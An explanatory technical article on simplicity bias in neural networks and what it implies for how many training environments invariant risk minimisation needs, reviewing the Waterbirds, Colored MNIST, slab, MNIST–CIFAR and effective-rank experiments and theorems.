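# Simplicity bias as a limit on which spurious features neural networks use

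## Why the number of spurious features matters, and the argument from simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks trained by gradient descent to prefer simple predictive features to complex ones. A feature is any property of an input that carries information about its label, such as the colour or outline of an animal in a photograph. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with photographs of bears and white swans. A classifier that uses only colour gets most of them right but fails on polar bears. A classifier that uses shape could get nearly all of them right, but it needs a more complicated boundary between the two classes.

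Several earlier papers used simplicity bias to explain why very large networks generalise well even though they can memorise random labels. The bias also matters for the more practical question of how many different sources of training data a network needs before it stops depending on patterns that hold in its training set only by accident.

### Core and spurious features

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study one such pattern. They placed birds from one collection of photographs on backgrounds from another and labelled each image as a waterbird or a landbird. Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The bird is the core feature, meaning that its relation to the label holds everywhere and the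 designer wants the network to use it. The background is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in training but may not elsewhere. The background becomes a shortcut if a trained network's decisions depend on it.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, with ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation), which minimises the average loss over all the training images. The network correctly classified every training image and 97.3% of the test images. But its accuracy was only 60.0% on the worst of the four groups formed by combining bird type and background. Even this is too high for a network that used only the background, which would misclassify almost every waterbird on land. When the researchers stopped ordinary training early, worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7% while average accuracy was still 93.8%, which is roughly what one would expect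 from a network that relied on the background alone. Networks trained on the same images can apparently depend on the background to very different degrees.

Whether a feature counts as spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, points out that if the task were to sort the same pictures by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, as with waterbirds and water. Others come from how people collect data. For example, a photographer's signature might appear on all the waterbird pictures and none of the landbird pictures. Such accidents can accumulate unnoticed, so a large dataset may contain many spurious features.

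### Environments and invariant risk minimisation

In a single pooled dataset, the core feature and the spurious features all predict the label, and nothing in the data shows which ones are spurious. A common remedy is to gather data from several environments, which are sources of training data that differ in how the spurious features relate to the label. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a hypothetical example of cow photographs from two countries. In one country 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in the other 90% do. Pasture strongly predicts "cow" in both countries, but the strength of the link varies, which shows that it is spurious. A cow's shape predicts the label equally well in both.

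Invariance-based learning makes use of this variation. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues propose, splits a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w, which turns those features into a prediction. Writing R_e for the average loss in environment e, the objective is:

minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,
subject to w ∈ arg min_v R_e(v ∘ Φ) for every training environment e.

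Like ordinary training, the method looks for the features Φ and classifier w with the lowest total loss, but it adds the constraint that the same classifier must be the best possible one in every training environment. If Φ kept the pasture, the best classifier for the second country would put more weight on green than the best classifier for the first. No single w would be optimal in both, so the constraint would rule out that Φ.

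The full problem is hard to solve because each constraint contains another optimisation problem. In practice, Arjovsky and colleagues fix w at 1 and add a penalty that is positive whenever slightly rescaling the network's output would lower the loss in some environment.

The researchers tested IRM on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The label indicates whether the digit is below five, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so the shape of the digit can give at most 75% accuracy. Colour agrees with the label for 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but for only 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, while IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. A network given only grey images scored 73.0% in the test, not far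 above IRM, so two training environments were enough to remove most of the dependence on colour. But colour was the only spurious feature the researchers had added.

### How many environments the theorems require

Let d_s be the number of spurious dimensions in the data. The available guarantees all come from simplified models, and most require more environments as d_s grows.

Arjovsky and colleagues assume that the label is a linear function of the core variables plus noise, and that the observed input is a linear mixture of core and spurious variables. Under these assumptions, they prove that a predictor that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments, provided there are d − r + d/r training environments that differ sufficiently from one another. Here d is the number of input dimensions and r is the rank of the representation, meaning the number of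 independent dimensions it keeps. The required number of environments grows linearly with d.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives a sharper result. In its model, the input is a linear mixture of core and spurious features. The core features follow a Gaussian distribution that depends on the label in the same way in every environment, while the spurious features follow a Gaussian whose mean and variance change with the environment. Data from each environment is assumed to be unlimited, so only the number of environments matters. The optimal IRM predictor then uses all the core features and nothing else if and only if there are more environments than spurious features (d_s), because each environment removes one degree of freedom. If there are d_s environments or fewer and the spurious means are linearly independent, some predictor satisfies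 the constraint, uses spurious features, and has a lower loss than the predictor based on core features, so perfect optimisation would lead to the wrong predictor.

*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) keeps the Gaussian model but replaces the IRM objective with a more direct procedure. The algorithm averages the inputs of one class within each environment, finds and discards the directions along which these averages differ, and fits an ordinary linear classifier to what is left. It needs d_s + 1 environments. A version for k classes pools the directions found in each class and needs ⌈d_s/k⌉ + 1 environments. In synthetic tests with five core and five spurious dimensions, the two-class algorithm reliably matched the best invariant predictor once it had more than five environments.

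With 1,000 spurious dimensions and, for the formula of Arjovsky and colleagues, 10 core dimensions, the counts come out as follows.

| Result | Environments required | For d_s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Arjovsky and colleagues | d − r + d/r | 1,101 (d = 1,010, r = 10) |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | more than d_s | 1,001 |
| Wang and colleagues, two classes | d_s + 1 | 1,001 |
| Wang and colleagues, ten classes | d_s/k rounded up, plus 1 | 101 |

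Rosenfeld and colleagues expect realistic high-dimensional data to have far more spurious dimensions than core ones, and fewer environments than either. If so, even 101 environments would be hard to obtain.

Under other assumptions, the number of environments needed is very different. Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic and report that two environments often sufficed in their experiments. In a synthetic regression with ten core and ten spurious dimensions, they used three environments, and IRM still estimated the weights on both kinds of variable more accurately than ordinary training did. Another algorithm from Wang and colleagues compares covariances instead of averages and needs only two environments for any d_s, provided that the variance of the spurious features differs between them.

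Rosenfeld and colleagues show that if the input is a non-linear function of the features, a predictor can look almost perfectly invariant in training and still rely on spurious features in any environment far enough from the training ones. Their guarantee for the linear case does not carry over, and only training environments that roughly cover the range of possible ones would help.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) may fail even in a tiny problem with enough training environments. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, a core bit for the digit and a spurious bit for the colour. In this problem, any two distinct environments are enough to determine all the invariant predictors. In one case, the core bit agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the colour bit agrees with it 80% of the time in one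 training environment and 75% in the other. The simplified form of IRM, with its penalty at full strength, then selects a predictor that depends more heavily on colour than the ordinarily trained one does. When colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the IRM predictor's squared loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for the ordinarily trained predictor and 0.18 for the truly invariant one. Adding training environments in which colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time does not change which predictor IRM selects.

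### The argument and its counterpoint

In the linear theorems every spurious dimension in the data counts towards d_s, whether or not a network would ever come to use it. Simplicity bias suggests that most of them never matter. The argument has three steps:

1. The number of environments that invariance-based learning requires grows with d_s.
2. A network trained by gradient descent uses only m spurious features, and m is far smaller than d_s.
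3. The training environments therefore need to vary only those m features, and something like m + 1 environments would do.

With d_s = 1,000 and m = 3, the two-class requirement would fall from 1,001 environments to 4.

Step 2 has the most direct experimental support. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) read earlier experiments as showing that networks learn only the simplest features that solve a task, even when more robust but more complex ones are present. They add that those experiments used partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. They set out to supply one for networks with a single hidden layer.

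Step 1 holds for the counts in the table but not for the covariance method, so it describes some algorithms rather than the problem itself. The theorems do not establish step 3, because they concern the best solution to an objective, while simplicity bias concerns the solution that training reaches. If its m preferred shortcuts stop helping, a network might start using some of the remaining d_s − m.

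The same bias can also keep a network from learning the core feature. Shah and colleagues report that networks can rely exclusively on the simplest feature and not respond at all to more complex ones that predict the label equally well. If that one feature is spurious, then m = 1 and the network does not use the core feature. On Waterbirds, such a network would distinguish water from land but would have learned nothing about birds. Two environments might be enough to expose the spurious feature, but removing it would leave the network with no feature to predict from unless further training taught it about birds.

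Three separate claims are at work here, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

- Networks use few of the features available to them. The argument about environments needs this claim and nothing stronger. A network that used five shortcuts out of 1,000, and the core feature as well, would satisfy it.
- Networks use only one feature. The counterpoint depends on this claim, together with the assumption that the one feature is spurious.
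- People can predict in advance which features a network will use. Anyone who wants to collect a small number of environments on purpose needs this, because they have to know what to vary. There are about 166 million ways to pick three features out of 1,000.

Predicting which spurious features a network will use also requires a measure of simplicity. Shah and colleagues define the simplicity of a feature by the smallest number of straight pieces in a decision boundary that gets the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. This works for artificial data, where the experimenter knows the boundary, but is much harder to apply to a background or a photographer's signature. Simplicity is also not the only influence on which features networks use. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, networks sometimes adopt a spurious feature that is no easier to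 learn than the core one, and they tend to adopt shortcuts when the core feature is noisier.

### Measuring reliance by randomisation

Test accuracy alone does not show which features a network uses, because a shortcut and a core feature can lead to the same answers. Shah and colleagues test whether a network uses a feature by randomising it. They replace the feature's value in each test example with the value from another example drawn at random, leave the rest of the input and the label unchanged, and measure accuracy again. This breaks the link between the feature and the label while keeping the feature's overall distribution.

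Take, for example, the two-bit version of Colored MNIST. When the two original training environments are pooled, the core bit alone gives the right label 75% of the time and the colour bit alone 85% of the time. These percentages are called the features' predictivity. Labels are evenly split, so guessing is right 50% of the time.

| The network decides by | Accuracy on unchanged data | Colour randomised | Core bit randomised |
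|---|---|---|---|
| colour only | 85% | 50% | 85% |
| core bit only | 75% | 75% | 50% |

Accuracy can fail to show that a network uses a feature. Kamath and colleagues calculated what ordinary training with squared loss would produce on this problem. When the colour bit points to the positive label, the output is about 0.89 if the core bit agrees and 0.31 if it disagrees. Both numbers are positive, so every decision follows colour, and the accuracies are those in the first row of the table. Yet randomising the core bit moves many outputs from 0.89 to 0.31 or back. Shah and colleagues therefore compare the network's raw outputs as well as its accuracy, and treat a network as invariant to a feature only if the distribution of outputs stays essentially the same when that feature is randomised. On this approach, a network's reliance on a feature is how much its output changes when that feature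 alone is randomised.

This test can undercount m if it randomises features one at a time. Suppose a network takes a majority vote among three shortcuts that are always right in training. Randomising any one of them leaves accuracy at 100%, because the other two outvote it, while randomising all three together reduces accuracy to 50%. The test also requires changing a feature without changing anything else, which is easy with separate bits and feasible with birds pasted onto backgrounds. It covers only shortcuts that someone has thought of, so the number it finds is a lower bound on m.

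## One simple feature beside many complex ones: the slab and MNIST–CIFAR experiments

Shah and colleagues tested networks on data they built, so they knew every feature in it and how simple each one was. In their synthetic datasets, each coordinate is a separate feature made from one of a few kinds of block. In a linear block, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so one cut at zero separates the classes. In a k-slab block, the classes alternate along the line in k separate regions. A 3-slab block has negative examples in the middle and positive examples on both sides, so a classifier needs two cuts to separate them.

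The experimenters measure simplicity by the number of linear pieces in the decision boundary. A linear block needs one piece and a k-slab block needs k − 1, so a 5-slab needs four and a 7-slab needs six. This number is a property of the data, so the experimenters can set it before training.

### Up to 249 unused features

The main dataset combines one linear feature with 49 five-slab features, and any one of these 50 features is enough to classify every example correctly. The researchers trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on it and then applied the randomisation test. They scored the networks by AUC (here the area under the precision–recall curve), which is 1.0 if a network ranks every positive example above every negative one and about 0.5 if it ranks them at random.

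Randomising the linear feature reduced the AUC to 0.5, whereas randomising all the slabs left it at 1.0 and hardly changed the distribution of the networks' outputs. Increasing the number of slabs to 249 and using a network with 2,000 hidden units gave the same result. Because all the slabs were randomised together, the test would have detected a network that relied on a majority vote among them.

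The networks could learn the slabs. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature and kept the same number of training examples, the networks reached 100% accuracy using slabs. The networks also preferred the simpler feature when none was linear. In a dataset with one 5-slab and up to 249 7-slabs, they used only the 5-slab.

The pattern also held with different optimisers and activation functions, with two common forms of regularisation, and with starting weights between a tenth and ten times their usual size. The NeurIPS area chair for the paper by Shah and colleagues had asked whether the pattern depended on having many complex features. It apparently does not, because a network given one linear feature and a single 7-slab also ignored the slab.

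These experiments did not include Transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a study of noisy parity functions (which depend on whether an odd or even number of certain bits are ones), describes later work on Transformers. That work found a simplicity bias so extreme that researchers could construct noisy datasets from which Transformers failed to learn.

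### Why gradient descent favours the linear feature

Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a simplified dataset. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has d coordinates:

x₁ = y (linear)
x₂ = ε(y + 1)/2, where ε is +1 or −1 at random (3-slab)
x₃, …, x_d = independent Gaussian noise

So x₂ is 0 for a negative example and either +1 or −1 for a positive one. The network has a single hidden layer of k ReLU units, which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise:

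f(x) = Σ_j v_j ReLU(Σ_i w_ij x_i)

The output weights v_j are fixed at ±1/√k, and the weights w_ij start at small random values. Training minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), so an example stops affecting the weights once y f(x) reaches 1.

Theorem 1 states that, for large enough d, after about 4/η gradient steps of size η, the following holds with high probability:

|w₁ⱼ| ≈ 2/√k
|w₂ⱼ| = O(1/(√(dk) log d))

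The weight on the linear coordinate is therefore at least order √d times the weight on the slab, ignoring logarithmic factors. The network barely uses the slab, but its test error on data from the same distribution is still close to zero.

The proof shows how this comes about. While every training example still has a positive loss, each step changes a unit's linear weight by about ηv_j/2, always in the same direction. For the slab, the positive examples with x₂ = +1 and those with x₂ = −1 pull the weight in opposite directions. The expected change is

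(ηv_j/4) [Φ((w₁ⱼ + w₂ⱼ)/‖w̄_j‖) − Φ((w₁ⱼ − w₂ⱼ)/‖w̄_j‖)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and w̄_j is the vector of the unit's weights on the noise coordinates. The two terms cancel exactly when w₂ⱼ is zero and nearly cancel when it is small. Meanwhile y f(x) grows by about η/4 per step for every example. After 4/η steps the linear feature alone has brought the loss close to zero, and the slab weight is still about as small as it was at the start.

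The theorem applies only when the number of dimensions, d, is enormous. The area chair for Shah and colleagues' paper pointed out that the proof assumes d > exp((8c/η)²), where c is a constant and η is the step size. With c = 10 and an unrealistically large step size of 1, d would still have to exceed e⁶⁴⁰⁰, a number with 2,780 digits. The synthetic datasets in the experiments had at most 250 dimensions. The theorem is better read as an account of the mechanism than as a guarantee about any network people might train.

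### Digits and vehicles

For a more realistic test, Shah and colleagues built each input from two halves, a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection and a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. Inputs in one class combine a zero with a car, and those in the other combine a one with a truck. They trained four standard image-recognition networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) on 50,000 of these inputs.

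All four networks relied on the digits. Randomising the photographs left the AUC at 1.00, while randomising the digits reduced it to between 0.50 and 0.53. Yet the photographs contain nearly enough information to do the task, since GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone. The result was the same with other digits and other pairs of vehicles.

A second kind of test supports this. The researchers looked for a single small change to the input that would make DenseNet121 fail on most images, and 99.3% of the change they found fell on the digit's pixels.

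A reviewer of Shah and colleagues' paper complained that it offered no way to measure simplicity outside its synthetic data, and asked whether MNIST is necessarily simpler than CIFAR-10. There is indirect evidence that it is, at least for these classes. A linear classifier gets 99.9% of the digits right but only 68.9% of the vehicles.

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained a small fully connected network on the same task, then swapped the digits between classes while leaving the photographs and labels unchanged. A network that relies entirely on digits should get every swapped example wrong, and this one got nearly all of them wrong. Training with Muon, a recent optimiser that puts relatively more emphasis on the less prominent directions in a network's weights, did not lead the network to use the photographs either.

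### A simple feature that is less accurate

In all these datasets the simplest feature is also perfectly predictive, so a network can reach 100% training accuracy by using it alone. Shah and colleagues therefore made the linear feature noisy. For 10% of examples, its value falls between −0.1 and 0.1 regardless of the label, so a classifier that uses only this feature can reach at most 95% accuracy. Each of the other 49 features is a 7-slab that allows 100% accuracy on its own.

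Fully connected networks of six sizes still reached only 94.0% to 94.9% test accuracy, even though the researchers had picked the best of 180 combinations of training settings for each size. Randomising the slabs barely changed accuracy, while randomising the noisy linear feature reduced it to 50%. Without the linear feature, networks of the same sizes learned the slabs and reached about 100%.

Training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, well above what the linear feature allows. The networks had memorised many of the ambiguous examples, even though any one of the slabs would have classified them all correctly. So a network that still has training loss after learning the simplest feature does not necessarily learn the next simplest one.

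This result may depend on the size of the training set, which had 40,000 examples. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) predicts that networks move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the amount of training data increases.

### The same result supports both sides

Shah and colleagues did not designate any of their features as core or spurious, and the implications of the experiment with 249 slabs depend on which features one treats as core and which as spurious.

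Suppose the linear feature is the core feature and all 249 slabs are spurious. Then d_s = 249, and the linear theorems would require 250 environments. But the network uses none of the spurious features, so m = 0 and ordinary training in a single environment is enough.

Suppose that the linear feature is spurious, one slab is the core feature, and the other 248 slabs are spurious. Again d_s = 249, but m = 1, so two environments might be enough to expose the shortcut, instead of 250. The network would still not use the core feature. The noisy version is worse, because there using the shortcut lowers the network's accuracy even on the training distribution.

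Which of these cases is more realistic depends on whether spurious features tend to be simpler than core ones. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that spurious features do tend to be simpler, but their experiments cannot test this.

One reviewer objected that, for any given bias, someone can construct a dataset on which it does harm. The area chair for Shah and colleagues' paper agreed and added that it is unclear what a "simple feature" of a natural photograph would be: a pixel, a patch, or the output of a filter. These objections weaken the claim that simplicity bias usually hides the core feature, and they equally weaken the argument for needing fewer environments. Most of these datasets contain exactly one simplest feature by design, so finding that m equals one is not surprising.

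### Attempts to make networks use the complex features

Shah and colleagues tried several ways of getting networks to use more than the simplest feature. In one experiment, they first trained a network on 7-slabs alone, then replaced an unused slab with a linear feature and continued training. They also tried starting this second stage from blends of the slab-trained weights and random ones. When the slab-trained weights made up less than half of the blend, the final network used only the linear feature. Above half, it still used slabs, but considerably less than before. Even a network that started from the unblended slab solution came to rely partly on the linear feature. Learning a complex core feature first therefore only partly protects that feature from a simple shortcut.

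Ensembles, which combine the predictions of several separately trained networks, did not improve accuracy when the linear feature was noisy. When the researchers raised the noise to 50%, each network got about 75% of test examples right, and ensembles of three, five and ten networks also scored 75%. All of the networks used the same feature and made the same mistakes, so combining their predictions did not correct any of them.

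Adversarial training trains a network on inputs altered in the most damaging way within a distance ε. The data contained ten 5-slabs and ten 7-slabs. A classifier that used all twenty features could withstand changes of up to about 0.62, while one that used only the 5-slabs could withstand changes of up to 0.30. For small ε, the trained networks became robust by using several 5-slabs at once, but they used no 7-slabs. The largest networks had perfect robust accuracy up to ε = 0.25. From 0.30 onwards, where the 7-slabs would have been needed, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%.

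A network with "extreme" simplicity bias can still use more than one feature. In this experiment the networks used several features from the simplest level and none from the next. If all ten 5-slabs were spurious, m could be as high as ten. On the digit–vehicle pairs, adversarial training greatly increased robustness, but according to Shah and colleagues the networks still did not use the photographs.

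Yunis got networks to use the photographs by preventing each new network from using what earlier ones had learned. After each round of training, he identified a few of the most important directions in each weight matrix, typically three. He then trained a new network that could not use those directions or any from earlier rounds. The first networks relied on whole digits, and the next ones relied on finer and finer details of the digits. The networks depended heavily on the photographs only in later rounds, when swapping the photographs between classes produced error rates above 60%.

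The digit, which looks like one simple feature, contained many usable ones, and the network used a series of these before it used the vehicles. This order matters for the argument about environments, because a network whose main shortcut is removed may likewise replace it with another simple one. The method needed no information about which features were spurious, but it did not scale well. Yunis found that in larger image classifiers it produced features no more diverse than those of networks trained independently from different random starting points.

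### Many equally simple features

The hardest case for the argument is data with many equally simple spurious features, because simplicity then doesn't favor any of them. Shah and colleagues created such a dataset, MS-5, in which every coordinate is an independent 5-slab. They used it to test ensembles and kept the training set small so that each network would overfit and have room to improve.

Different networks relied on different slabs, depending on their random starting weights. Each network alone was about 75% accurate. Combining five increased accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and combining ten increased it by about 20. This is the opposite of what happened with the noisy linear feature. Part of the gain may come from averaging out the effects of overfitting, but the ensembles also used more slabs than any single network did.

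Shah and colleagues do not report how many slabs each network used, so MS-5 does not give a value for m. It does show that m for one network can be much smaller than the number of features that networks trained on the same data might use. Suppose each network used three of 50 spurious slabs, chosen at random. A second network would have an 83% chance of sharing none of the first network's slabs, and ten networks would together use about 23 different slabs.

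This makes it harder to choose which features to vary. With one linear feature among slabs, an experimenter could predict the shortcut from the data alone. With 50 equally simple slabs, they would have to train a network and test it to find out which three it used. Environments that varied only those three would not protect against a second network, trained from a different random start, that relied on some of the other 47.

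## Counting the directions a classifier uses: Imagenette and Waterbirds

Experimenters can count the features a network uses in a slab dataset because every coordinate is a feature. Photographs have no such list of features, so Morwani and colleagues instead count directions in the input space, where a direction is a fixed weighted sum of an input's coordinates. By this measure, a network is simpler if its decisions depend on fewer directions. Researchers can estimate this number for datasets they didn't build, which they can't do for the linear pieces that Shah and colleagues counted.

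### The mixed-input test

A projection matrix P keeps the part of an input x that lies in a chosen subspace and removes the rest. The matrix P⊥ keeps what P removes, so x = Px + P⊥x. For two inputs x₁ and x₂ from the data, the mixed input Px₁ + P⊥x₂ combines the part of x₁ inside the subspace with the part of x₂ outside it.

A classifier f has low-dimensional simplicity bias if some P meets three conditions:

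1. The rank k of P, which is the number of directions it keeps, is much smaller than the number of input dimensions.
2. With probability at least 1 − ε₁, f gives the mixed input the same label as x₁.
3. A new classifier trained only on P⊥x has an accuracy within ε₂ of f's.

The second condition means that f hardly uses anything outside the subspace, and the third means that what it leaves unused would have been enough for the task. An earlier version of the paper had a stricter second condition, which required f's raw output on the mixed input to be close to its output on x₁.

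For example, let x₁ = (2, 1, −1) be a positive example and x₂ = (−2, 0, 0) a negative one, and let P keep only the first coordinate. Then

Px₁ + P⊥x₂ = (2, 0, 0).

The first coordinate comes from the positive example and the other two from the negative one. A classifier that uses the sign of the first coordinate labels this input positive, as it does x₁, while one that checks whether the last two coordinates are zero labels it negative. The procedure is the randomisation test from the slab experiments, applied to directions instead of named features.

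### A theorem for one linear feature among many others

Morwani and colleagues prove that this bias occurs in what they call the independent features model. Write z₁, …, z_d for the coordinates of one input. The model assumes that the coordinates are independent once the label y is fixed:

p(z, y) = r(y) ∏ᵢ qᵢ(zᵢ | y).

The theorem adds three assumptions about the coordinates:

- A single cut on z₁ separates the classes. It is at least γ for positive examples and at most −γ for negative ones.
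- No single cut on any other coordinate does so, because negative examples can take the value 0 there and positive examples can take both −1 and +1.
- At least one of those other coordinates still separates the classes perfectly, with a non-linear boundary.

There can be any number of non-linear coordinates. The network has one infinitely wide hidden layer of ReLU units. It starts in the "rich regime", meaning its initial weights are scaled so that the hidden units change substantially during training.

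The argument has two parts. An earlier result by Chizat and Bach covers networks of this kind trained with cross-entropy loss and infinitely small gradient steps. If training converges, and some technical conditions hold, it converges to a maximum-margin classifier. This is the classifier that makes the smallest value of y f(z) as large as possible for a fixed total size of the weights. Theorem 4.1 then states that for γ ≥ 1 and data with bounded density and support, there is exactly one such classifier. Written out, it is

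f(z) = [ReLU(1 + γz₁) − ReLU(1 − γz₁)] / (4√(1 + γ²)).

Only z₁ appears in the formula, so the bias holds with k = 1 and ε₁ = ε₂ = 0. As in Shah and colleagues' proof, a non-linear coordinate has opposite effects on different positive examples, so the best use of a hidden unit's limited total weight is to put it on z₁.

This result is much more general than Shah and colleagues' theorem, which dealt mainly with one linear and one non-linear coordinate. But it assumes that training converges, which nobody has proved for these networks. It also requires γ ≥ 1, so it does not cover the slab experiments, where the linear feature came as close to zero as 0.1. The networks in those experiments still behaved in the same way.

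A second theorem concerns the "lazy regime", in which the initial weights are scaled so that the hidden units barely move and the network acts like a method with fixed features. The theorem applies to only one dataset, where z₁ = γy and every other coordinate is ±1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. For large d, and γ between 7 and a small multiple of √d, the predicted label again depends only on z₁. A change of order γ in that coordinate can flip the prediction, while another classifier could withstand changes of order √d.

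### Effective rank

After a finite amount of training, a weight matrix never has a rank of exactly one, because small weights remain in many directions. Morwani and colleagues therefore track its effective rank. Let σᵢ be the singular values of the matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs along each of its principal directions. Then

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ².

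Suppose a matrix has two non-zero singular values, 3 and 1. Their squares are 9 and 1, so p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1. The sum −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is about 0.325, and the effective rank is e^0.325 ≈ 1.38. The ordinary rank is 2, but most of the stretching happens along one direction. If the two singular values were equal, the effective rank would be exactly 2.

Roy and Vetterli (2007) introduced the measure in *The Effective Rank* using unsquared singular values, which would give 1.75 here. Figures from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

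### Ranks measured on photographs

Morwani and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The network turns each image into 2,048 numbers. They froze the ResNet and trained only a small network, called a head, that takes those numbers as input. The head had a single hidden layer, with 100 units in the experiments on the smaller datasets.

Imagenette consists of ten fairly easy ImageNet classes, and its binary version keeps two of them, the tench (a fish) and the English springer (a dog). The researchers also used Waterbirds and the pairs of digits and vehicles from the previous section.

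In the rich regime, the effective rank of the head's first layer fell sharply towards the end of training. The researchers chose P to keep the top few singular directions, then mixed inputs as described above. The percentages are averages over three runs.

| Dataset | Directions kept (k) | Accuracy on unchanged inputs | Accuracy, rest randomised | Accuracy, kept directions randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
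| Binary Imagenette | 1 | 93.05% | 89.94% | 49.53% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.52% | 75.89% | 9.33% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.88% | 91.47% | 62.51% |
| Digits and vehicles | 1 | 99.69% | 94.15% | 55.20% |

Randomising more than 2,000 directions lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 5.5 points, while randomising the few that remained lowered it to about the level of guessing, which is above 50% for Waterbirds because landbirds are the larger class. The third condition also held, most clearly on Waterbirds, where a second head trained on the unused directions was almost as accurate as the first.

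In the lazy regime, the effective rank of the weights stayed high throughout training. The researchers still found a suitable P by searching for one that let the unchanged head predict correctly from Px and left almost no information it could use in P⊥x. This P needed more directions: 15 for ten-class Imagenette, 6 for Waterbirds and 2 for digits and vehicles, though still 1 for binary Imagenette. The fit was poor on ten-class Imagenette, where accuracy fell from 79.97% to 68.25%. The effective rank of the weights can therefore be high even when the head's predictions depend on few directions.

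Even in the rich regime, randomising the remaining directions changed the heads' raw outputs by 25% to 39% of their size. The heads therefore relied on those directions to some extent by the stricter standard that Shah and colleagues used, which compares outputs as well as accuracy.

The Waterbirds accuracies barely reflect errors on rare combinations of bird and background, because Morwani and colleagues weight each combination by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land count for only about 1%. In the lazy regime, randomising the rest lowered this weighted accuracy by only 0.79 points, from 90.46% to 89.67%, yet 20.74% of the predicted labels changed. If every image counted equally, that many changes between two classes would lower accuracy by at least 1.7 points, even if they corrected every original mistake. Most likely, many of the changes fell on the rare combinations, which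 are the ones that show whether a network depends on the background. In the rich regime, 6.78% of the labels changed.

The architecture also accounts for part of the reduction from 2,048, because a head with 100 hidden units can depend on at most 100 directions regardless of training.

### Why hidden units end up sharing directions

The theorem for the rich regime requires linearly separable data. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, drop that requirement and study early training instead.

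They start from very small weights, so the network's output is close to zero on every example and all n examples pull on the weights with equal strength. Consider a hidden unit with input weights v and output weight u. Ignoring a slight smoothing of the ReLU that the proof needs, the unit follows, to a good approximation,

du/dt = G(v), dv/dt = u∇G(v), where G(v) = (1/2n) Σᵢ yᵢ ReLU(v · xᵢ).

G depends on the data but not on the other units, so each unit evolves on its own. Units whose direction reaches a global extremum of G grow fastest, and the others remain negligible by comparison. The number of these extrema does not depend on the network's width, so extra hidden units align with existing directions instead of adding new ones. A second theorem shows that, under a mild condition on the data, this alignment lasts until the weights have grown to an ordinary size.

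Tsoy and Konstantinov fully work out the case of data patterned like the exclusive-or function. Positive examples cluster around (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and negative ones around (0, 1) and (0, −1), so no straight line separates the classes. G then has four extreme directions, one for each cluster. A network with 20 hidden units has about a 99% chance of finding all four. In an experiment with 4,096 hidden units, almost all lined up with these four directions, and the few that did not had smaller weights.

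In a related result, *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) concludes that the hidden units of a trained network align along a limited number of directions, and that the limit depends on the training inputs.

These counts are not the same as the rank of P. The exclusive-or network has units pointing in four directions, but the four lie in a plane, so the rank is 2.

### One direction can combine hundreds of features

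The argument about environments requires m, the number of spurious features that a trained network uses, to be small. The rank can differ greatly from m, so estimating m from the rank can mislead. Yunis takes a similar step when he treats the top-ranked directions of a weight matrix as its most important features.

A classifier that labels inputs by the sign of the sum of their three coordinates passes the mixed-input test with k = 1, even though it uses all three features. If P keeps only the direction (1, 1, 1), then for the earlier inputs x₁ = (2, 1, −1) and x₂ = (−2, 0, 0), we get Px₁ = (2/3, 2/3, 2/3) and P⊥x₂ = (−4/3, 2/3, 2/3), so the mixed input is (−2/3, 4/3, 4/3). Its coordinates sum to 2, as do those of x₁, so the classifier gives both the same label.

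The same is true of every linear classifier with two classes. Its output, w · x + b, depends on x only through the single direction w, even if w puts weight on all 2,048 coordinates. The decisions of a linear classifier with c classes depend on at most c − 1 directions. The rank of 1 on binary Imagenette is therefore what any linear classifier would have, and the rank of 10 on ten-class Imagenette is one more than a linear classifier could have.

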